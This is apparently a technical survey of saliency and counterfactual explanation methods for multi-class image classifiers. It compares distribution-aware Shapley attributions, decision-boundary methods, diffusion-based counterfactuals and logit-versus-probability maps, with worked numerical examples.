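| SHAP-KL | −1.596 | −0.073 | −0.618 |
| REAL-X | −1.879 | −0.068 | – |
| Integrated gradients | −1.443 | −0.128 | −0.635 |
| LIME | −1.594 | −0.095 | −0.614 |
| SHAP | −1.598 | −0.097 | −0.615 |
| SHAP-S | −1.623 | −0.095 | −0.614 |
| SmoothGrad | −1.718 | −0.130 | −0.634 |
| FastSHAP | −1.851 | −0.088 | −0.627 |
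| Grad-CAM | −1.988 | −0.069 | – |

The retinal images fall into five grades of diabetic eye disease. FastSHAP-KL did best on them, but integrated gradients, a single-class method, came second, and REAL-X came ninth of the ten. SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL estimate the same Shapley values, yet their scores differ by 0.196. SHAP-KL uses a divergence as its payoff and SHAP-S uses one class's probability, but their scores differ by only 0.027, and their confidence intervals overlap. On these images, the estimation method evidently mattered more than the choice of payoff. For scale, giving all five grades equal probability on every image would score −1.609.

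The comparison on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, is cleaner because SHAP-KL and SHAP-S used the same number of sampled subsets and differed only in the payoff. SHAP-KL scored much higher (−1.008 versus −1.461), but this score favors the divergence that SHAP-KL uses as its payoff.

Results on the other two datasets were mixed. On the ECGs, REAL-X was barely ahead of Grad-CAM. On the discharge summaries, LIME and SHAP-S did best, and the single-class methods also had the better average. But both tasks have only two classes (a heart conduction fault or none, and readmission or none), so the probability of one class determines the other, and these results cannot show whether including more classes helps. The methods still differ because SHAP gives a feature more credit the further it raises the predicted class's probability, whereas SHAP-KL takes credit away when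 the probability overshoots its final value.

Jethani and colleagues recommend distribution-aware methods over maps made for the true label, but say it is unclear whether these methods are preferable to maps for the predicted class. For that choice, they advise drawing an inclusion curve for the model in question. They also point out that there may be no single ranking of features that is best for every number of features. For example, two features may predict the label perfectly together but poorly apart, while a third is almost perfect alone, so the best single feature is not in the best pair. They did not test whether exaggerated class probabilities lead people to worse decisions.

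### The average over classes

SHAP-KL is closely related to the single-class maps it is meant to replace. Writing out the divergence gives

v(s) = Σ p_c log p_c(x_s) − Σ p_c log p_c(x)

The second sum is the same for every set of visible regions, so it cancels when we subtract the value without a region from the value with it. The first sum is an average of the log-probabilities of all the classes, weighted by each class's probability on the full image. Shapley values are linear in the payoff, so SHAP-KL's map is the same weighted average of the maps for the separate log-probabilities.

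| | Weight | Body | Ears | Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of hare | 0.574 | 0.265 | 0.492 | −0.214 |
| Log-probability of rabbit | 0.348 | 0.265 | −0.508 | 0.286 |
| Log-probability of fox | 0.078 | −1.235 | −0.208 | −0.014 |
| SHAP-KL (weighted average) | | 0.149 | 0.089 | −0.024 |

The ears have the highest score in the hare map but an almost equally large negative score in the rabbit map, so averaging cancels much of their score. The body supports both leading classes, so little of its score cancels, apart from the fox's small contribution. Averaging therefore gives more weight to evidence that the likely classes share than to evidence that separates them. The face changes the margin between hare and rabbit by half a logit, yet it almost disappears from the averaged map.

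Swapping the names "hare" and "rabbit" throughout the classifier would only reorder the terms in the sum, so the SHAP-KL map would not change. The map therefore cannot show which class a region supports, even though it uses every class probability. One can compute weighted contrast from a single probability, yet it separates evidence for a class from evidence for its rivals.

Jethani and colleagues expect a distribution-aware map to balance evidence for and against a class. In their example, a model estimates a patient's risk of death at 52%, and a clinician starting a shift has time to read only the highlighted parts of the patient's notes. A map for the predicted class could omit all the evidence against that class, while a distribution-aware map should highlight both kinds in a suitable ratio. A short selection may not achieve this balance. SHAP-KL's two highest-ranked patches are the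 body and the ears, the same pair that makes the hare look more likely than it is. No other pair comes closer to the original probabilities, so the error comes from using only two patches rather than from the ranking.

### Masks that preserve the prediction

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 search for one small region that keeps the classifier's output nearly unchanged. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025) and *EXP-CAM* (2025) train a mask for each image using the same KL divergence as SHAP-KL and a penalty on the visible area. *EXP-CAM* includes the divergence to discourage masks that keep the right label but distort the other probabilities.

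Both also add a second term, the negative log-probability of the predicted class, to keep the top label the same. The divergence is smallest when the hare's probability on the masked image matches its original value of 0.574, while the label term is smallest when that probability is 1. If the two terms had equal weight and nothing else mattered, the best compromise would be (0.574 + 1) / 2, or 0.787. The label term therefore brings back some of the exaggeration that the divergence is supposed to prevent, by an amount that depends on the weights.

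In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) let the user choose whether the mask preserves the probability of one class, the summary vector from which a vision transformer computes its logits, or the separate vectors for the image patches. Changing only this choice produced different masks. Preserving the summary vector exactly would also preserve every class probability, so a mask for it comes close to an explanation of the whole class distribution. But the vector may contain details that hardly affect any class, and the mask has to preserve those too.

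Learned masks can also preserve a prediction by signalling the label through the positions they select. This can happen in L2X and INVASE, two earlier methods, because they train the network that selects features together with the network that predicts the label from them. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, cite a case with handwritten digits in which the selected feature was a single black background pixel, whose position alone predicted the digit with more than 90% accuracy. REAL-X and SHAP-KL avoid this by training the predicting network on random masks, which contain no such signal. *Hide&Seek* (2026) shows that L2X and INVASE can leak information in a wider range of settings than earlier work had shown, with any number of classes.

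Puli and colleagues describe a subtler problem that random masks do not solve, in which one input determines which other input matters. In their example, if a patient with chest pain has an abnormal level of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, a heart scan helps to predict whether the patient will die. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. An explanation that highlights only the scan omits the troponin result that made the scan relevant.

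They reduce this to three coin tosses, a, b and c. When c is heads, the label copies a with 90% reliability, and when c is tails, it copies b. Someone who sees only a should give the matching label a probability of 0.7 rather than 0.9, because c might have been tails. If an explanation may show only one toss and must stay as close as possible to the full distribution, it will show whichever of a or b the label copied. It will never show c, because c alone leaves the label's probability at 0.5. So a short explanation chosen to preserve the whole distribution may not reveal everything that determined its selection. In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) derive the conditions under which a selection leaks nothing and propose a method that provably meets them.

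### Flips from one class to another

*Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) keeps the whole distribution while showing the contrast between classes. It treats the classifier's output as a random draw of one class according to its probabilities, and measures how often revealing a region would change the draw. It uses the same random numbers before and after, so a region without any effect changes nothing. Averaging over sets of visible regions, as for a Shapley value, gives the probability that a region flips the result from one particular class to another.

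In the three-patch example, the ears flip rabbit to hare with a probability of 0.163, and the face flips hare to rabbit with a probability of 0.077. The body never causes a flip between these two, but it flips fox to hare with a probability of 0.117 and fox to rabbit with a probability of 0.095. The body therefore matters to the classification, but it does not help separate the hare from the rabbit.

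Franceschi and colleagues applied the method to a photograph that a network labelled "Egyptian cat". The ears and tail were most likely to change the result from "fox squirrel" to "Egyptian cat", a paw was most likely to change it from "plastic bag", and parts of the face were most likely to change it from a terrier. On a simpler task, classifying irises by four measurements, the method ranked the measurements differently from the usual ranking for about 80% of the training examples. The usual ranking adds up the absolute values of a feature's Shapley values across classes.

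The drawback is the number of maps. Even after Franceschi and colleagues merged all but the 25 most probable classes for the cat into one class called "other", 650 possible flips remained, each with its own map. They therefore also drew a summary that shows only the most probable flip at each point, which is compact but hides the other possible flips there.

### A vector for each region

In *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024) object that divergence-based scores measure how strongly a feature changes the prediction but not the direction of the change. They replace the single number with a vector that has one entry per class.

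Their mathematics comes from the study of compositions, such as the proportions of minerals in a rock. In a composition, only the ratios between the parts carry information. The Aitchison geometry, named after the statistician John Aitchison, therefore adds two compositions by multiplying them entry by entry and rescaling the result to sum to one. A composition with equal entries acts as zero, because adding it changes nothing. The logarithms of the ratios add in the ordinary way, so one can calculate Shapley values with them as usual.

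Each feature has a Shapley composition, a list of positive numbers that sum to one. Adding the compositions of all the features to a base distribution gives the classifier's prediction. Noé and colleagues use the average prediction over the data as the base. The compositions below are for the three-patch example and instead use the prediction for a grey image, where the classifier gives each of the three animals a probability of one third.

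| | Hare | Rabbit | Fox | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.100 | 1.22 |
| Ears | 0.536 | 0.197 | 0.266 | 0.73 |
| Face | 0.258 | 0.426 | 0.316 | 0.36 |

Multiplying the entries in each class's column and rescaling the three products gives the probabilities 0.574, 0.348 and 0.078. A patch's strength is the length of its vector in this geometry. Strength ranks the patches in the same order as SHAP-KL, but the entries also show what each patch does. The body has equal entries for hare and rabbit, so it only rules out the fox. The margin of hare over rabbit, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the hare entry to the rabbit entry, is 0 for the body, 1.0 for the ears and −0.5 for the face.

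If both methods treat hidden patches the same way, Shapley compositions and SHAP-KL start from the same numbers. The body's scores for the three log-probabilities are 0.265, 0.265 and −1.235. Taking their exponentials and rescaling gives the body's composition, 0.450, 0.450 and 0.100. SHAP-KL averages the three scores into one number, from which they cannot be recovered. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) reports a related result for the naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that treats the features as independent within each class. Distances between cases computed from Shapley values exactly match those computed from log-odds only if one keeps a separate number for every feature and class.

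Noé and colleagues prove that Shapley compositions are the only attribution in this geometry that is linear in the model, gives equal scores to features with equal effects, and divides the whole change from the base to the prediction among the features. These are the standard Shapley properties, carried over from single numbers to compositions. The theorem is a reason to use Shapley compositions only if one accepts that ratios are what matters. The strength counts a tenfold change in the probability of a negligible class as much as a tenfold change in the probability of the runner-up, so with a thousand classes, hundreds of irrelevant ones could dominate it. This affects SHAP-KL less because it weights each class by its probability.

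The first real example is an iris of the species versicolor. Petal width and petal length have the greatest strength, 1.27 and 1.02, compared with 0.36 and 0.28 for sepal width and sepal length. The composition for petal length has almost no component (0.01) in the direction of virginica. Petal length therefore helped to separate versicolor from the third species, setosa, but left the weight of virginica nearly unchanged, which a single importance score for petal length could not show.

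One can draw the compositions as arrows on a flat page for three classes, and in a three-dimensional plot for four. With more classes, a reader has to choose which comparisons to see. Noé and colleagues arrange the classes in a tree and plot the balance between two branches, such as the digit 1 against the digits 7 and 8. One of their plots for ten digits shows that balance and the balance of 0 against 6, but it leaves out 2, the digit in the image being explained. They also use bar charts, which show all ten classes but need a separate chart for each feature.

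Images make the difficulty worse because they have so many features. In a test with four digits, Noé and colleagues reduced the 64 pixels of each image to six combined features to keep the plot readable. The amount of computation also grows with the number of features, and their algorithm assumes that features are independent, but neighbouring pixels are not. A coarse map of 14 by 14 regions for a network with a thousand classes would contain 196,000 numbers. Choosing two classes and mapping the log-ratio of their entries reduces this to one number per region, but the user must again name a foil.

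Later work has used the geometry more than the explanations. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) cites Shapley compositions and predicts that the same approach will replace one-against-the-rest comparisons in other problems with many classes. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which covers financial text, still uses the older practice of computing Shapley values separately for each class's probability, and notes that subtracting the values for two classes explains the difference between their probabilities.

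In *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*, AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022) call a set of answers a "complete explanation" if it accounts for all the class probabilities. The set has to answer "why P?", "what if not P?" and "why P, rather than Q?" about a prediction P. They answer all three questions with variants of Grad-CAM. In a seismic image, the map for "why fault?" marked the area around a geological fault, and the map for "why fault, rather than salt dome?" followed the fault itself more closely. The map for "what if the fault did not exist?" highlighted ordinary rock layers.

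The argument for completeness divides a two-class classifier's total probability of 1 among the features used and not used for each class. This division is valid for any set of features, so it does not show that the Grad-CAM variants find the right ones.

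## Explaining the decision boundary itself

Class probabilities do not show how much a photograph would have to change before the classifier gave it another label. Wang and colleagues think an explanation should be about this change. In their view, classifying an input means placing it on one side of a decision boundary, and the important features are those that determine which side it falls on.

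### Distance and direction

In the three-patch example, let each patch have a strength, which is 1 in the photograph and 0 when the patch is grey. The photograph is then the point (1, 1, 1) for body, ears and face. One unit of strength changes the margin of hare over rabbit by 0 for the body, 1.0 for the ears and −0.5 for the face. The vector (0, 1.0, −0.5) is therefore the normal of the boundary between the two classes, and it matches the max-contrast map. The shortest route to the boundary runs directly against the normal, and its length is the margin divided by the normal's length:

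0.5 / √(0² + 1.0² + 0.5²) = 0.5 / 1.118 = 0.447

It ends at (1, 0.6, 1.2). The body stays at 1, the ears fall from 1 to 0.6, and the face rises from 1 to 1.2. At this point, hare and rabbit both have a logit of 1.68.

The class probabilities determine the margin but not the distance to the boundary. Suppose a second classifier gave the same three logits for the photograph, but one unit of ears raised its margin by 10 and one unit of face lowered it by 9.5. The margin would still be 0.5, but the boundary would be only 0.036 away. The probabilities also don't determine the direction to the boundary, since any patch could be the decisive one with a margin of 0.5.

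The distance depends on the allowed changes. If no patch can be stronger than it is in the photograph, the nearest boundary point is (1, 0.5, 1), at a distance of 0.5. The distance also depends on which boundary is meant. The nearest point where hare and fox have equal logits is 1.2 away, at about (−0.08, 0.50, 1.14), but rabbit has the highest logit there, so this point is not on the decision boundary.

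### Finding a nearby piece of the boundary

Wang and colleagues point out that, for a linear classifier with two classes, standard methods such as the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and the averaged gradient inside integrated gradients already give the normal to the decision boundary, up to a scaling factor and a constant. Other directions can also raise the score, but Wang and colleagues regard only the normal as faithful to the classification.

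In the piecewise linear networks that Wang and colleagues study, the gradient at the image may differ from the normal of the nearest piece of the decision boundary. The gradient is constant only within a region of images that activate the same neurons, and the nearest piece may lie in another region. Wang and colleagues prove that if the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance around the image, it differs from that normal by at most λ times the distance to the piece.

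Their two methods start from a point near the boundary:

1. Run three adversarial attacks on the image x, and keep the closest point x′ that the network labels differently.
2. For the boundary-based saliency map (BSM), compute the gradient of the predicted class's logit at x′ instead of at x.
3. For boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG), average the gradient of that logit along the straight line from x′ to x, and multiply the average by x − x′.

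The line in step 3 usually crosses several regions, so BIG combines information about several nearby pieces of the boundary.

Both methods take the gradient of one logit, which is normal to the decision boundary only if the classifier has a single output. With several classes, the normal is the gradient of a margin. In the three-patch example, the hare logit has the same gradient everywhere, so BSM returns the ordinary hare map of 1.5, 0.7 and −0.2, in which the body scores highest. BIG's path never changes the body, so the body scores 0, while the ears score 0.28 and the face 0.04. If BIG used the margin instead of the hare logit, the scores would be 0, 0.4 and 0.1, which add up to the margin of 0.5.

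The face gets a positive score here, although it is evidence for the rabbit, because BIG scores the difference between the photograph and the boundary point, and the face is weaker in the photograph than in the boundary point. More generally, in a linear model with one output, both x − x′ and the gradient are multiples of the boundary's normal, so BIG's scores are proportional to the squares of the normal's entries and cannot be negative.

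### Results on ordinary and robust networks

Wang and colleagues tested the maps on 1,500 ImageNet photographs with boxes drawn around the objects. They used a standard ResNet-50 and a robust one, which was trained on images altered by attacks so that small changes would not fool it. In the table, "Overlap" is the area shared by the box and the positively scored pixels, divided by the total area the two cover. "Inside" is the share of the map's total positive score that falls in the box. "Positive" is the sum of the positive scores in the box divided by the sum of the absolute values of all scores in the box. AGI is an earlier method that follows an attack's winding path instead of a straight line.

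| Method | Standard: overlap | Inside | Positive | Robust: overlap | Inside | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| BSM | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| AGI | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
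| BIG | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

BSM, the method closest to the original idea, did no better than the plain gradient. Wang and colleagues conclude that one piece of the boundary is not enough and that BIG succeeds because it includes more pieces. BIG's large lead in the "positive" column is probably due mostly to the squaring effect, though Wang and colleagues suggest that the choice of starting point may explain part of it. The fairest comparison is with ordinary integrated gradients, which differ from BIG only in starting from a black image. BIG's advantage over them in the first two columns is real but modest on the standard network.

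Another practical advantage of BIG is that the user does not have to pick a colour for the starting image, because BIG takes its starting point from the classifier. Integrated gradients that start from a black image give black pixels a score of zero, so parts of a black dog are missing from the map, and the same happens to a white dog when the starting image is white.

However, the boundary search often failed, finding a differently labelled point for only 72.1% of images on the standard network and 74.1% on the robust one. For the others, it returned the last point of the first attack, which had not crossed any boundary.

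In the paper's experiments, robust training also brought ordinary attributions closer to boundary-based ones. On ImageNet, the average distance between the plain gradient and BSM was 8.48 for the standard network and 0.41 for the robust one. The distance between integrated gradients and BIG fell from 17.07 to 0.69. These figures probably exaggerate the change in direction. A robust network's output changes more slowly, so its gradients tend to be shorter, and two short vectors are close together even if they point in different directions. Comparing angles would have avoided this problem.

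A second result partly avoids this problem because it concerns only the standard network. The closer an image's plain gradient was to BSM, the better the gradient located the object, with correlations of 0.40 for overlap and 0.46 for the share inside the box. Wang and colleagues infer that for a robust network, the standard methods give nearly the same explanations as the boundary search with less computation. But robust training produces a different network, so this doesn't help explain a decision that an ordinary network has already made. SmoothGrad may be a partial substitute. It equals the plain gradient of a smoothed version of the network, and on 500 images, its distance from the boundary-based version shrank as the noise increased.

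### Dividing a margin with a named foil

The user may be asking about a boundary other than the nearest one. Someone who asks why a dog is a beagle rather than an English foxhound is asking about the boundary between those two breeds, even if the photograph is closer to the boundary with a third. The concept scores of Visser and colleagues explain the margin between any two classes the user names.

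Their ten visual patterns per class come from non-negative matrix factorisation, which rebuilds the activity of the network's penultimate layer approximately as a sum of patterns, none of them in a negative amount. Write u_i for the amount of pattern i in an image and v_i for the pattern itself. The scores are integrated gradients of the margin, starting from an image with none of the patterns. If only the linear classification step follows the layer, the calculation reduces to

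score of pattern i = u_i · (w_a − w_b)·v_i

where w_a and w_b are the final weights for the target and the foil. The vector w_a − w_b is the normal of the boundary between the two classes in the space of this layer's features. In that space the boundary between any two classes is perfectly flat, so there is no need to search for it with attacks.

For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, one pattern that mattered a lot for recognising beagles mattered much less for telling them from foxhounds. To check the ranking, Visser and colleagues removed patterns one after another and recorded the margin. The margin moved in one direction as they removed patterns that favoured one breed, then reversed when they reached those that favoured the other, as expected if the signs are right.

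Visser and colleagues also tested whether the top patterns are specific to the chosen pair. For 12 target classes, they removed the two highest-ranked patterns and compared the change in the pair's margin with the change in a broader contrast, such as all dogs against everything else. For beagle and foxhound, the removal also strongly affected the contrast between dogs and non-dogs. As the foil became less similar to the beagle, the effect on the pair grew relative to that on the broader contrast. They take this as a sign that the scores capture meaningful structure. But a ranking by ordinary importance might well show the same trend, because removing a dog-like pattern lowers the beagle and foxhound logits together, while a truck's logit hardly changes.

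Scores computed with the beagle's patterns are not directly comparable with those computed with the foxhound's. As a next step, Visser and colleagues suggest using a single set of patterns for all classes.

### Swapping in parts of another photograph

A counterfactual image is a changed version of the photograph that the classifier assigns to another class. It shows what different ears would look like, which a map can leave out even when it shows that the ears matter.

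*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes an early method that copies features from a real photograph. The user chooses a rival class and supplies an image that the network assigns to it. The network converts both images into grids of feature cells. The method tries replacing each cell of the original with each cell of the other image, keeps the replacement that most raises the rival class's log-probability, and repeats this until the predicted class changes. With the 7-by-7 grids in the bird experiment, each step has up to 2,401 possible replacements.

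On 200 bird species, changing the class took an average of 5.3 replacements when the rival was a similar species and 7.4 when it was chosen at random. Different photographs of the same rival species led to the same first cell in the original 78% of the time, compared with 42% for different rival species, so the explanation depends much more on the choice of rival species than on the choice of photograph. The method can also help diagnose mistakes. When the network mislabelled a red-winged blackbird as a bronzed cowbird in a photograph where the red wing spot was hard to see, the method copied in a red spot from another blackbird.

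The replacements happen inside the network, so the result may not correspond to any actual picture. Goyal and colleagues illustrated the replacements by pasting the matching image regions together, and in one case another bird's legs replaced a bird's head. The original and replacement regions showed the same body part only 20% of the time. In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) required the parts to match and reported explanations 27% more consistent in this respect.

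Goyal and colleagues also tested whether their explanations help people learn. In short sessions, 26 graduate students learned to tell two bird species apart, with feedback after each mistake. They later classified 78.8% of test images correctly when the feedback had included counterfactual explanations, 74.3% when it had included Grad-CAM maps and 71.1% when it had only told them they were wrong. The advantage over Grad-CAM was far from statistically significant, so the study gives little reason to think counterfactuals teach better than maps of one class.

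### Generating the altered image

Newer methods generate a complete picture with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses one without further training. It adds a moderate amount of noise to the photograph, then removes it in 60 steps. At every step, it estimates the clean image and gives this estimate to the classifier. The classifier's gradient then steers the next step towards the target class, while penalties keep the image similar to the original. A mask limits the changes to the 5% or 10% of pixels with the largest gradients. The method recomputes the mask at every step, so the editable area can follow a mouth as it begins to smile.

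MaskDiME changed a smile classifier's label on every photograph of a face. It also changed the label on every street scene, where the classifier had to choose between driving on and slowing down. On ImageNet, where classifiers have a thousand classes, it turned horses (sorrels) into zebras or the reverse in 99.7% of cases, and cougars into cheetahs or the reverse in every case. DiME, the older method it builds on, failed on every image of these pairs.

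The mask accounts for much of the image quality. On the smile task, the method changed the label every time with or without a mask, but adding one lowered its FID from 15.94 to 0.71. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that large unchanged areas can bias this measure. They also note that noisy gradients may put the mask in the wrong place on ImageNet. Another method, RCSB, produced more realistic ImageNet images, with an FID of 8.0 for horses and zebras, compared with 32.5 for MaskDiME.

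*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the process about three times faster. It keeps the image at one fixed noise level and revises it up to 15 times, using a network that predicts the clean image in a single step. It stops once the target class reaches a probability of 0.85. Without this rule, the smile classifier's label changed just as often (99.9%), but the FID rose from 1.98 to 3.47 and more facial attributes changed by accident. The rule makes the edits smaller, but it doesn't stop them at the boundary, because with two classes a probability of 0.85 is already 1.7 logits into the target class. All five tasks in the paper had two classes, so the results don't show how well the method handles many classes.

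A high success rate shows that most generated images crossed the boundary, but not that every visible change helped them cross. It doesn't give the distance to the boundary either, because the diffusion model and the penalties also influence where each image ends up.

### Crossings that nobody can see

The change needed to cross the nearest boundary is often invisible, which is a problem for explanations based on it. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, images were on average 0.55 away from the boundary of the standard ImageNet network. A change of that size, spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, moves every value by about a third of one brightness level out of 256. A person comparing the two pictures would see no difference and learn nothing about what separates the classes.

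Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, ran into this problem with their own method, which moves an image gradually towards another class. For most of their clothing examples and their blood-cell example, the first image to cross the boundary looked like the original with imperceptible noise added. Visible features of the other class appeared only further on. They also blurred the generated images, assuming that this destroys such noise, and checked whether the images kept their new label. On both datasets, 99% of the first images across the boundary did, so the blur test evidently misses some of the changes that they describe as adversarial.

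If a change too small to see switches the prediction from hare to rabbit, the classifier really is that sensitive, and an explanation that leaves this out arguably makes it look more sensible than it is. Including such changes is useful for someone who wants to know how secure a prediction is, but someone who wants to know what distinguishes a hare from a rabbit still needs a change they can see.

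There are two main ways to get one. The first is robust training, which moves the boundary further from the images, to an average distance of 2.6 for the robust network in the paper by Wang and colleagues, so that crossing it takes a larger change. The second is to keep the network and restrict the search to realistic images. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) describes how one such method, ACE, passes the classifier's gradients through a diffusion model, which filters out adversarial directions. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, also prune the adversarial part of the gradient, which lets them explain an ordinary network without help from a robust one. But with this filtering, the distance measured is to the nearest realistic image of the other class, which can be much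 further away than the boundary.

### What the generator adds

Realistic images create a different problem, because a generator that has learned what faces or zebras usually look like may add details that the classifier does not use. If it adds a smile and also narrows the eyes, the user can't tell whether the classifier responded to the mouth, the eyes or both. Chowdhury and colleagues object that methods with separate encoders and generators neglect the features and boundaries that the classifier itself has learned.

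Their alternative, Mirror-CFE, first decides where the counterfactual should lie in the classifier's own feature space and only then draws it. As in the calculation for Visser and colleagues' method, the boundary between two classes is flat there. Mirror-CFE treats it as a mirror and moves the image's features z straight towards their reflection:

z_k = z − 2k · (m / |w|²) · w

Here w is the target class's weights minus the original class's, |w| is its length, and m is the margin of the target over the original class at z. The formula in the paper divides by |w| only once, which is correct only if |w| is 1. At k = 0.5 the features reach the boundary, and at k = 1 the margin has its original size but the opposite sign. If the three patches were the features, these two points would be (1, 0.6, 1.2) and (1, 0.2, 1.4). A decoder turns each point into a picture, and a series of these pictures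 shows the image changing gradually from one class to the other.

The decoder is still a generator, so it can add details that are not in the classifier's features. Chowdhury and colleagues train it to produce realistic images, and because the classifier's features lack fine detail, they also give the decoder detail from the original photograph. To limit additions, they feed each picture back into the classifier and penalise differences from the intended features and probabilities. This discourages additions that change the classifier's response, but not those that leave it unchanged, which are the ones that could mislead a user.

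The masks in MaskDiME and FiRe reduce the problem by leaving most of the image unchanged. FiRe changed 1.71 facial attributes on average when it edited smiles, compared with 2.78 for MaskDiME. A more direct approach is to undo the parts of the edit one at a time and record the margin after each. If restoring the original eyes leaves the margin unchanged, the generator's change to the eyes was not needed. Some changes that seem to come from the generator alone may still be informative. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* gives the example of a classifier that stops classifying a person as blond when a beard is added.

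### Comparing with real examples instead

In *DiffCAM*, Li, Zhao and colleagues reject the decision boundary as the basis for an explanation. They imagine a model that uses earlier reading and writing scores to predict whether a student will pass a language test. The writing score influences the prediction more, so the quickest way across the boundary is mainly to raise that score. But one student predicted to fail already writes as well as the average passing student and is weak only in reading. Li and colleagues think the explanation should be the reading score, because that is where the student differs from those who pass.

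DiffCAM therefore compares the image with a group of real reference images, which may come from one rival class or from many. It averages each image's final feature maps into a list of features, and looks for the direction that separates the image from the group most clearly, relative to the variation within the group:

w = S⁻¹(z − μ)

where z holds the image's features, μ is their average over the reference group, and S measures how the features vary together within the group. The entries of w then serve as the weights for the feature maps, as the averaged gradients do in Grad-CAM. The same formula appears in Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method for drawing a boundary between two groups. DiffCAM thus ends up with the normal of a boundary too, but one that it has fitted itself, between this image and the reference group.

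DiffCAM therefore works on networks that have no classes, but does not account for how a classifier uses the features. If the hares in the reference group all sit on grass and the hare in the image being explained sits in snow, the map may highlight the snow even if the classifier gives it no weight.

One possible compromise is to keep the model's weights but measure from a typical member of the other class instead of from the boundary. Suppose the model's score is 0.3 times reading plus 0.7 times writing, and the pass mark is 65. The student has 40 for reading and 70 for writing, and scores 61. The average passing student has 75 and 70, and scores 71.5. The shortest route to a pass adds about 2 points of reading and 5 of writing, but the 10.5-point gap between the two students comes entirely from reading. The example is therefore a good argument about what to compare the student with, but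 not for leaving the classifier's weights out of the explanation.

DiffCAM located objects in ImageNet photographs about as well as the best of four other methods. On chest X-rays, it marked areas of possible pneumonia somewhat better than Grad-CAM (average precision of 0.492 against 0.467). Li and colleagues also compared it with Goyal and colleagues' method on pairs of similar bird species, using human annotations of the parts that differ. Of the area DiffCAM highlighted, 61% was correct, against 57% for the older method, and it highlighted 17% of what it should have, against 12%. These annotations record how the birds differ, regardless of what the network relies on, so they are better suited to evaluating a method that compares images with real examples than one that explains the classifier's boundary.

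## What a logit and a probability each leave out

DiffCAM does not need the classifier's scores because it compares an image with real examples. Nearly every other method starts from a score for one or more classes, and its map depends on whether that score is a logit or a probability. Some critics object to logits because a logit map can change when no prediction does, while others object to probabilities because their gradient almost disappears when the classifier is confident.

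### The same predictions with a different map

Suppose someone adds the same function g(x) of the image x to every logit. The probability of class a becomes

exp(z_a + g) / Σ exp(z_k + g) = exp(g) exp(z_a) / (exp(g) Σ exp(z_k)) = p_a

Adding the same function g of the image to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the factor exp(g) cancels in the softmax. But the gradient of the logit changes from ∇z_a to ∇z_a + ∇g. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that g can be any function, so a logit's gradient map can show any pattern while the predictions stay the same. They call individual logits and their gradients "meaningless on their own".

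The margin between two classes avoids this problem because g cancels in the subtraction. The log-probability also avoids it. Its gradient, ∇z_a − Σ p_k ∇z_k, stays the same when ∇g is added to every logit's gradient, because the probabilities sum to one.

If the face adds 2 more to each of the three logits in the three-patch example, the logits become 4.0, 3.5 and 2.0, but the probabilities are still 0.574, 0.348 and 0.078. The hare's logit map for body, ears and face changes from (1.5, 0.7, −0.2) to (1.5, 0.7, 1.8), so the face goes from being slight evidence against a hare to being the most important patch.

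We can even subtract the hare logit from all three logits. The hare logit is then zero for every image and its map is blank, while the rabbit's map becomes (0, −1.0, 0.5) and the fox's becomes (−1.5, −0.7, 0.2). Statisticians often fix one class's score at zero in this way. The body therefore supplies three quarters of the hare logit in only one way of writing the classifier.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated the effect on VGG19, a network trained on ImageNet. They added a connection that feeds the activity in one corner of the last feature maps equally into every logit. This left the probabilities unchanged, but Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits now highlighted that corner for every class. Maps computed from the probabilities did not change. Further training would not remove the connection, because the training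 loss depends only on the probabilities, which the connection does not affect. Lerma and Lucas warn that someone could alter a publicly shared model this way to undermine trust in it, and that users would find the change hard to notice.

A shift can also hide evidence. Oh and Noh point out that it can turn a positive score negative. If the body added 2 less to every logit, its score in the hare map would be −0.5, and Grad-CAM, which discards negative values, would show nothing there.

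Adding a constant to every logit does not change gradients, but it affects methods such as LRP, which divide up the logit's value. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2, an early language model, whose raw logits for the target word are around −100, so LRP mostly explains this arbitrary offset. The paper instead explains the logit minus the average of all the logits or, where there is an obvious foil, the margin between the two logits.

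### Why logit maps usually look sensible

Defenders of logits can reply that nobody has tampered with most networks, and that these networks' logit maps usually highlight the object. Srinivas and Fleuret accept this, but ask why the maps have so much structure if the training loss permits any pattern.

Their answer treats the classifier as a model of the images themselves. Suppose that

exp(z_i(x)) / Z

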